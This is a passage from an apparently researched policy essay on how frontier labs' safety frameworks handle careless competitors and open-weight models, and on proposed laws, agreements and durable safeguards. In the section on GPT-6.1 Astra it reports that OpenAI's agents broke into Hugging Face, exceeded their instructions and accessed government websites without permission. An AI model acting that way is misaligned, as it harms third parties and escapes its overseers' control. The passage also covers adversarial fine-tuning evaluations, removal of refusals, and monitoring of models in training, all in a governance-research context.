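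OpenAI's researchers therefore trained versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make them. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they used practice challenges that involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. These versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both areas. That result satisfied the framework without reference to other developers, so OpenAI didn't need section 4.3.

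But the researchers also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with existing open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of those models scored about as well. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability available to the public but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI said that both findings contributed to its decision.

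One objection to comparing a new model with existing ones is that the baseline moves with each release. Once OpenAI published gpt-oss, the next developer could count it as an existing model. If each new release is 5 percent more capable than the best one before it, no single release looks like a substantial advance, but the tenth is 63 percent more capable than the model that came before the first.

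Each release changes what is already available, and a developer can't undo that by holding back its next model. But if every developer compares its model only with what is already available, no one is accountable for the combined effect of many small increases in risk. A fixed comparison point, such as the tools of 2021, avoids this problem. The finding that gpt-oss fell below High was therefore a better reason to release it than its similarity to other open-weight models.

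Mistakes also cost more when a developer publishes weights, because it can't restore a safeguard if misuse increases.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

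Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all acted but nobody can get the result by acting alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

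Suppose a careful lab and a careless one are equally likely to build a very powerful AI first. The chance of a disaster is 5 percent if the careful lab wins and 20 percent if the careless one does, so the overall chance is 12.5 percent. If the careful lab pauses and nothing else changes, the careless lab wins and the chance rises to 20 percent. But the careless lab may be taking fewer precautions partly because it has a rival. If the pause led it to take enough care to lower its own risk to 10 percent, a disaster would be less likely than if both labs had continued. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how competitors would respond to a pause, and there is little evidence about that.

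Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the promise before any careless rival had tested it. Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new version. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the protections the old policy called for, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic didn't mention customers leaving for less restricted models.

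Anthropic says that under the rewritten policy it will maintain or improve its protections against people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as its original ones. So the rewrite weakened a promise about the company's own conduct but did not permit users to do anything new.

The weakened promise still mattered. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it, but a company with no policy would have the same freedom.

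#### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the general promise with three narrower ones in an appendix to the policy, two of which concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic would classify a model this way if the model could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

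| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
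| A competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor that is careless. In that case, neither promise to delay applies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves much like this, taking full precautions when it is far ahead and taking risks when a rival is close behind. The promise to match careful competitors improves on that behavior because it gives each lab a reason to show the others that it is being careful.

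Anthropic also sets rules for using the baseline argument, which is that other developers' models would pose the same risk anyway. If it concludes that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, and it relies partly on this argument to justify going ahead, it must explain this in a published risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and precautions with competitors' and describe what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

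OpenAI limits how far it may lower its safeguards, whereas Anthropic mostly specifies who has to agree to the change and what it has to disclose. OpenAI's limit would be more useful when the competitor is a closed lab with fairly good safeguards. If the competitor is an open-weight model with almost none, Anthropic's requirement that more people approve the decision may be the stronger protection, provided that the board and the trust are willing to refuse.

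### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind also said, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It argued that some precautions benefit society much less unless the whole field adopts them. This condition is looser than OpenAI's clause because Google DeepMind did not promise to announce a change or to stay more careful than the least careful developer.

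The company has since revised its framework. In September 2025, it described a more detailed process for assessing risk, including an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added a new kind of capability level in some areas. Neither change is about competitors.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, places a model at the critical risk level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. A model that gives the same help as existing tools doesn't meet that definition, so Meta wouldn't need an exception to release it. Meta was the best-known American developer of open-weight models at the time, and each model it published could become one of the existing tools against which it judged the next.

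OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning impossible with existing tools. But OpenAI's example of existing tools is those available in 2021, which excludes later AI models from the comparison.

### Which developers the clauses cover

OpenAI's clause refers to "another frontier AI model developer", and Anthropic's appendix refers to "competitors". Neither specifically mentions companies that publish weights. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had the leading closed labs at least partly in mind, but open-weight developers could trigger both provisions too.

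An open-weight developer would in some ways be the easiest for OpenAI to cite. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer's model has High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards, and it can download an open-weight model and test both points itself. A closed rival's safeguards are partly secret, and its most capable model may be unreleased.

An open-weight developer would have to be much closer to the frontier to affect Anthropic's promises, because two of the three apply only to highly capable models. But a single open-weight competitor at that level could release Anthropic from both of its promises to delay. Anthropic doesn't define "soon", but a developer a few months behind might well count as one that will soon have a highly capable model. It would also struggle to make a strong argument that the risk was contained, since anyone could remove the model's restrictions.

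#### Whether a lab has used them

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used section 4.3, since it would have had to announce doing so and hasn't. It had a plausible opportunity in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 without safeguards against offensive hacking, although it's uncertain whether Kimi K3 met OpenAI's definition of High. Instead, OpenAI gave more vetted users access to its cybersecurity models. Kimi K3 could still have influenced OpenAI, because section 4.2 lets the company take other developers' models into account without announcing it.

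The clause stayed in force through that period. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said it would keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside it. In the new document, OpenAI bases its decisions about acceptable risk on a model's capabilities, its safeguards and a margin for safety, and doesn't list competitors' behavior as a factor.

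Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. According to its own record of changes, the only change to the promises that depend on competitors was the clarification that the company could pause in other circumstances. Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced that any of the three situations applies.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

The frameworks allow a lab to relax its safeguards when its rivals are careless, but OpenAI became stricter in the second half of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed piece by piece as it added protections. On 7 August it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities.

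OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI had also begun to monitor more of its models' activity during training and testing, and it estimated that this monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity itself. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

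On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response.

Four weeks later, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, accessed government websites without permission.

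These delays are good evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, in which competition prevents any lab from waiting. OpenAI faced closed rivals and rapidly improving open-weight models, and it still gave up time and computing power. However, the delay to GPT-6.1 Astra was short, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The episode is much weaker evidence about restrictions on users. OpenAI shelved the model because it might act without permission, whoever was using it. The baseline argument hardly applies to that danger, because an unsafe model from another company doesn't make OpenAI's agents any less likely to break into a government website. Customers also suffer when an agent exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the problem, much like the chatbot provider in Tsoy's model, but it has no such reason to restrict users who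 are willing to harm strangers.

Outside pressure may also have influenced the decision. OpenAI announced the delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was already under pressure over the misuse of its models. Sam Altman had joined other executives in calling for a slowdown. OpenAI has since said that it will work with other frontier labs on common standards and advocate international agreement on when development should slow or stop. A company has less to lose by waiting if it expects its rivals to slow down too.

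OpenAI may eventually replace section 4.3. In August it promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that companies in fields such as aviation and nuclear power have to make. It was still writing the rules and hadn't said whether a rival's carelessness would count as a reason to accept a weaker case.

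## Rules and agreements that could keep restrictions in place

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reserved the option to take fewer precautions if a competitor is careless. A rule that also bound the competitor would remove that excuse. Most of the rules and agreements proposed in 2026 would either make it harder for closed labs to loosen their restrictions or make open-weight models a worse alternative, but none of the proposals would cover everyone who publishes weights.

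### Agreements among labs

If closed labs agreed to keep a restriction, customers could no longer avoid it by switching to another closed lab, but they could still switch to an open-weight model. Suppose four labs like the one in the worked example, each with 200 frustrated customers, agree to stay strict. Without an open-weight alternative, a lab that broke the agreement would win its rivals' 600 frustrated customers, worth 4,200 at a price of 7. If an open-weight model had already drawn away all 800, the lab could win them back, for 5,600. In this example, open-weight competition increases the gain from breaking the agreement by a third, before subtracting the harm.

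The main agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page, deliberately light-touch pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

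*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

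The accord mainly concerns how companies supervise their own models, including how they stop the models from hacking other systems. As Duball describes it, the accord doesn't specify which user requests a model should refuse, so a lab could apparently meet every deadline and still let the public use its model to write exploits. An auditor with access to a lab's filters might at least make it harder for the lab to loosen them quietly. No Chinese developer has signed, and neither has Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model.

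In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July, 1,324 employees of the labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. If every leading lab slowed down together, each could keep a promise to test or pause without falling behind. That would relieve the pressure described in the race model, but a novelist blocked by a content rule could still switch to an open-weight model.

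American law generally prohibits competitors, including AI labs, from agreeing to restrict what they offer, and a safety motive is not a reliable defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The leading labs have asked Congress for legal protection to cooperate on security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). That protection might not cover an agreement about which requests to refuse. A law that required the same restriction of everyone would avoid the problem, because the labs wouldn't need an agreement.

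### Testing before release

In July 2026, Amodei set out Anthropic's position on open-weight models. He called for mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He argued that lawmakers should use test results to judge whether open-weight models are more dangerous, rather than assume so in advance.

If a government could block an open-weight model that failed such a test, open-weight models would be less likely to supply the help with hacking and biology that closed ones refuse. They would still supply erotic role-play, which these tests wouldn't cover. A minimum standard would also stop a closed lab from citing a careless rival to justify going below it.

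*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
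| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organizations | The government must approve a model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the lags measured in 2026, open-weight models would match today's best closed models well before then.

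Testing at release would also catch only some of the loosening. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter in August, two months after it released the model. A law that covered only new models would have missed the change. One version of a Massachusetts bill could catch more such changes, because it would require independent tests every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Anthropic endorsed that version, while OpenAI endorsed one without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

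Laws already in force rely more on the labs' own documents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections under the AI Act. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that companies still partly define what compliance means and don't have to disclose judgments such as when to stop testing.

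A lab that secretly abandoned its safety framework could now get into legal trouble. But if the framework already permits weaker safeguards when a competitor is careless, the lab can loosen its restrictions and still comply with the framework.

#### Whether testing protects incumbents

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily meet. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026), Sacks compares an AI regulator to the offices that issue American driving licenses. He predicts long queues for approval and an advantage for China, which he says won't adopt the same constraints.

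Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although large chains probably find the rules easier to follow. China has stricter laws than the United States on labeling AI-generated content.

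The restaurant comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because a restaurant can comply by cleaning its kitchen, while a developer that publishes weights may have no way to comply with a rule that its safeguards must keep working afterward. Exemptions for small companies don't help once an open-weight model reaches the frontier. The original FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), scaled its requirements to the developer's size, which would protect a startup much better than it would protect Meta.

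Some defenders of open models also accept testing. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues against licensing and broad liability, but would accept mandatory outside evaluations before release if necessary. It supports restricting an open model only if the model poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. The two sides disagree more about how strong the evidence must be before a government blocks a release than about whether to test.

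An incumbent can also benefit from weak rules. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had drafted for lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Hashim judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is under current law (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

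#### How a weak rule can lower safety

A safety rule can make a product less safe if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies, which then agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then decides how safe to make the model, and after that the specialist decides how much safety to add. Either company can withdraw if it would lose money.

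In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, because buyers pay for safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, the results are:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
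| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer invests in safety because doing so raises the final safety level and therefore its revenue. If the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway, the developer can leave all the work to it. With these numbers, the same happens under any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist. A minimum of 0.38 would lower final safety by almost a quarter, while one of 0.6 would raise it. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak rule lowers final safety for any division of revenue that gives each company a share.

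Rules that apply to both companies can double safety and increase each company's profit. The companies couldn't achieve this by themselves, because the specialist moves last and would profit by adding less safety than it had promised. The rules make its promise believable. This may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

A law that covered only the hospitals, banks and software companies that use AI could therefore lead closed labs to do less to make their models safe. The three bills in Congress avoid this by regulating developers. But the danger arises only where buyers pay for safety. If a restriction protects people other than the buyer, an unregulated lab may do so little for safety that even a weak rule can't reduce it much.

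### Limits on open-weight models

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei wrote that some officials were also reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

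Such a ban would give American businesses a worse alternative to closed labs. In early December, the best American open-weight model was nearly twice as far behind the closed frontier as Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Raschka's count. Closed labs would then have less reason to fear losing business customers over refusals, which would weaken the revenue argument for loosening restrictions. But criminals would ignore the ban, so it would barely affect the baseline argument. Amodei opposes the ban partly because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It would also hurt security teams like Hugging Face's, which turned to a Chinese model when a closed one refused to help.

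Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies opposed restrictions in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. Willison counted 235 signatories by early August. They argue that open-weight models lower costs, keep customers from depending on a single supplier and let many researchers look for faults. They concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'.

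Google and OpenAI signed the letter after initially holding back, but Anthropic did not. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, agreed that open-weight models increase competition and give customers more control, but disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders. He fears that an attacker could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells only closed models. The signatories have a better case on hacking than on biology, because defenders can sometimes fix a software flaw within days.

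#### Safe harbors and tiered release

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving labs protection from antitrust law if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American models instead of Chinese ones, which independent tests have found much easier to jailbreak.

The trade might help labs cooperate on security, but it would also give frustrated customers a better alternative. Uncensored copies of an American model that refuses dangerous requests at launch would probably appear within days, as they did with gpt-oss. So the evaluation would have to measure what a model can do after someone removes its refusals. Most models released on the schedule would then be ones that don't help much with weapons, and closed labs would gain little by citing them.

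Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Anyone could download most models. For the riskiest, only approved researchers could have access, either by getting the weights or by working with the model in a controlled environment without them. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already restrict access in a similar way.

This would keep dangerous models out of the general market, but developers would have to pay for the checks and monitoring. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that some models might never be safe enough to publish, which would leave most of the world without them. AI Frontiers warns that permanently keeping open models behind the frontier would force businesses and researchers to rent essential technology from a few companies. That drawback is greatest for models that are useful in many fields and only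 slightly dangerous, and is easier to justify for a model that can design a pathogen.

#### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the developer charges for them or they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice recommends that developers of all general-purpose models adopt safety measures before release, and that developers of open-weight models focus on these measures, along with clear documentation and warnings to users.

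Exemptions of this kind can lead a developer to publish a model it would otherwise have kept closed. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this happens. In its theoretical setup, a regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open-source and sets a penalty, such as the cost of extra paperwork, for developers whose models fall below that level. The developer then chooses how open to make its model, and a specialist decides whether to adopt and improve it.

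Opening a model costs the developer some revenue and adds documentation costs, but improves its reputation and shifts hosting costs to users. The developer chooses to qualify as open-source if

*p* > *θ*[*α*₀ + (*δ* − *ε* − *c*)*α*₁]

where *p* is the penalty and *θ* is the required openness on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model's performance is *α*₀, and its performance after the specialist's improvements is *α*₁. The developer's share of revenue is *δ*, its gain in reputation is *ε*, and hosting costs are *c*. The formula applies only if the developer would still make money.

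Suppose a developer earns 100 from a closed model, and opening it enough to qualify as open-source would cost 40. If the penalty for keeping it closed is 30, the developer will pay, but at 50 it will open the model. If a stricter definition of open-source then raises the cost of opening to 120, the developer will keep the model closed and pay the 50. At a penalty of 110 it will withdraw the model, because it would lose money either way.

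Better models generally earn more when closed, so a developer needs a larger penalty or exemption before it will publish one. A well-chosen rule can make both the developer and the specialist better off when the model is weak, but it mostly moves profit from the developer to the specialist when the model is strong. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their economic model leaves out safety risks. Europe's exemption probably does little to increase competition at the frontier, since it doesn't cover the most powerful models. A more generous exemption could increase the pressure on closed labs to loosen their restrictions, even if it didn't address what models refuse.

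### Liability for harm

A law or court decision that makes labs pay for more of the harm their models cause would make loosening less profitable. In the worked example, loosening was more profitable than vetted access when the lab bore only 300 of the harm. If the lab had to bear 600, it would gain 800 by loosening, less than the 850 from vetted access.

The biggest recent cases are about what AI models did on their own. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A separate class action, which Duball describes, alleges that the break-in violated a California law on computer access and that the agents' autonomy is no defense. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. These measures give labs a strong reason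 to control their agents, but much less reason to refuse a user who deliberately asks for help with an attack.

Laws on intimate images deal with users more directly. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Websites must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies no matter which model made the image, so switching from a closed lab to an open-weight model doesn't protect the person who posts it. The law may reduce demand for such images, but it mostly doesn't cover people who make them and never share them.

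Minnesota went further and banned tools that make these images, but xAI blocked the ban in court. Virginia and Oregon have instead accused xAI's parent company of misleading consumers about its safeguards. The weakness of that approach is that a company could reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

AI Frontiers objects that liability for misuse puts open developers at a disadvantage, because they can't control what others do with their models and may have no clear way to comply. A law could avoid this by making only the companies that operate a model liable, including those that host open-weight models, and exempting developers from liability for what others do with the weights they publish. Closed labs would keep their restrictions, but some misusers would switch to models they could run themselves, so total harm might fall by less than it appeared to from the labs' own records.

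### Safeguards that survive publication

If developers could publish models that stayed safe after other people modified them, people could no longer get the most dangerous help from open-weight models. This would weaken both arguments for loosening restrictions, and anyone could still download the models.

Removing dangerous material from the training data has the best evidence behind it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The models remained poor at the subject even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Nobody knows whether filtering works as well for models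 hundreds of times larger. Cutting hacking data also did not stop Kimi K3.1 Pro from being good at hacking.

Amodei mentions modular training, which Anthropic has studied with the company AE Studio, as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. It aims to confine risky knowledge to a separate part of the model, which a developer can leave out of the published version. Unlike filtering, this could let the developer train one model and give the full version only to approved users.

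Özcan and colleagues discuss three other methods. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards harder to remove. Encryption can prevent people without a key from modifying the parameters. Unlearning is meant to erase dangerous knowledge after training, though further training may bring it back. All three were at an early stage in 2025. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model for a harmless purpose, and ordinary tests often miss the damage.

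Even a perfect method for making safeguards durable would help only if developers adopted it. They would have to give up abilities that attract legitimate customers, and users could keep an older version, as they did when Stability filtered Stable Diffusion. A law requiring safety tests could give developers a reason to adopt it anyway, because a model with durable safeguards would be more likely to pass.

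### Distillation and chip exports

Another approach is to slow open-weight developers. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against smuggling, and deter large-scale distillation. He argues that China can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips, and that distillation brings Chinese models to within a few months of the frontier. His main concern is authoritarian governments' military power and repression, but these measures would also hold back many open-weight models, since the leading ones come from China.

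Slower progress in open-weight models would weaken the baseline argument, because fewer dangerous abilities would be available elsewhere. Its commercial effect is less certain. In the worked example, if chip controls cut the open-weight model's net value to frustrated customers from 6 to 4, a closed lab could start to win them back by loosening its restrictions, so the controls would increase the pressure to loosen. The controls would remove that pressure only if they cut the value below 1.

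Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, calls Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. The July letter's signatories reply that distillation is a common and useful way to improve and test models, and that narrow legal and commercial measures should deal with its unlawful uses. Axios reported that supporters of open models also worry that broad rules could catch developers who did nothing wrong. It can be hard to prove where a model's training data came from, especially now that so much online text is AI-generated.

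Rules on chips are also hard to enforce. In December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of this, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Published weights and developers abroad

No government can recall weights that people have already copied, so Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and thousands of uncensored models will remain available. But they won't improve much without further training, and software companies can fix the flaws these models find. A new rule could still keep the next generation of open-weight models from adding to what is available. That matters most in biology, where published models may not yet provide all the help an attacker would need.

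Governments can also regulate the companies that host open-weight models, from Amazon and Microsoft to smaller firms such as Together AI and Fireworks, according to the Manhattan Institute. Because few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, a rule for hosts would affect most of its users. Hosts could check customers' identities and filter requests, much as closed labs do. But a determined group could rent computers and run its own copy, and small models can run on a laptop.

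A national rule has even less influence over foreign developers. If a model from the Chinese company Moonshot failed a safety test, the United States could stop its own companies from hosting it, but Moonshot could still publish the weights for anyone in the world to download. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, "which means even the CCP would need to be on board".

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on dangerous abilities. The government now seems more concerned about such abilities. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month, an essay in Qiushi,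 the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

Neither statement commits China to restricting open-weight releases, which have helped its companies win users around the world. Z.ai and Moonshot took their precautions over hacking without any announced requirement. Amodei thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten China too. An agreement limited to biology would be easier to reach than a general one, but it would mainly protect restrictions that closed labs have been slow to loosen. Labs would still face competitive pressure to loosen their restrictions on hacking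 and adult content.
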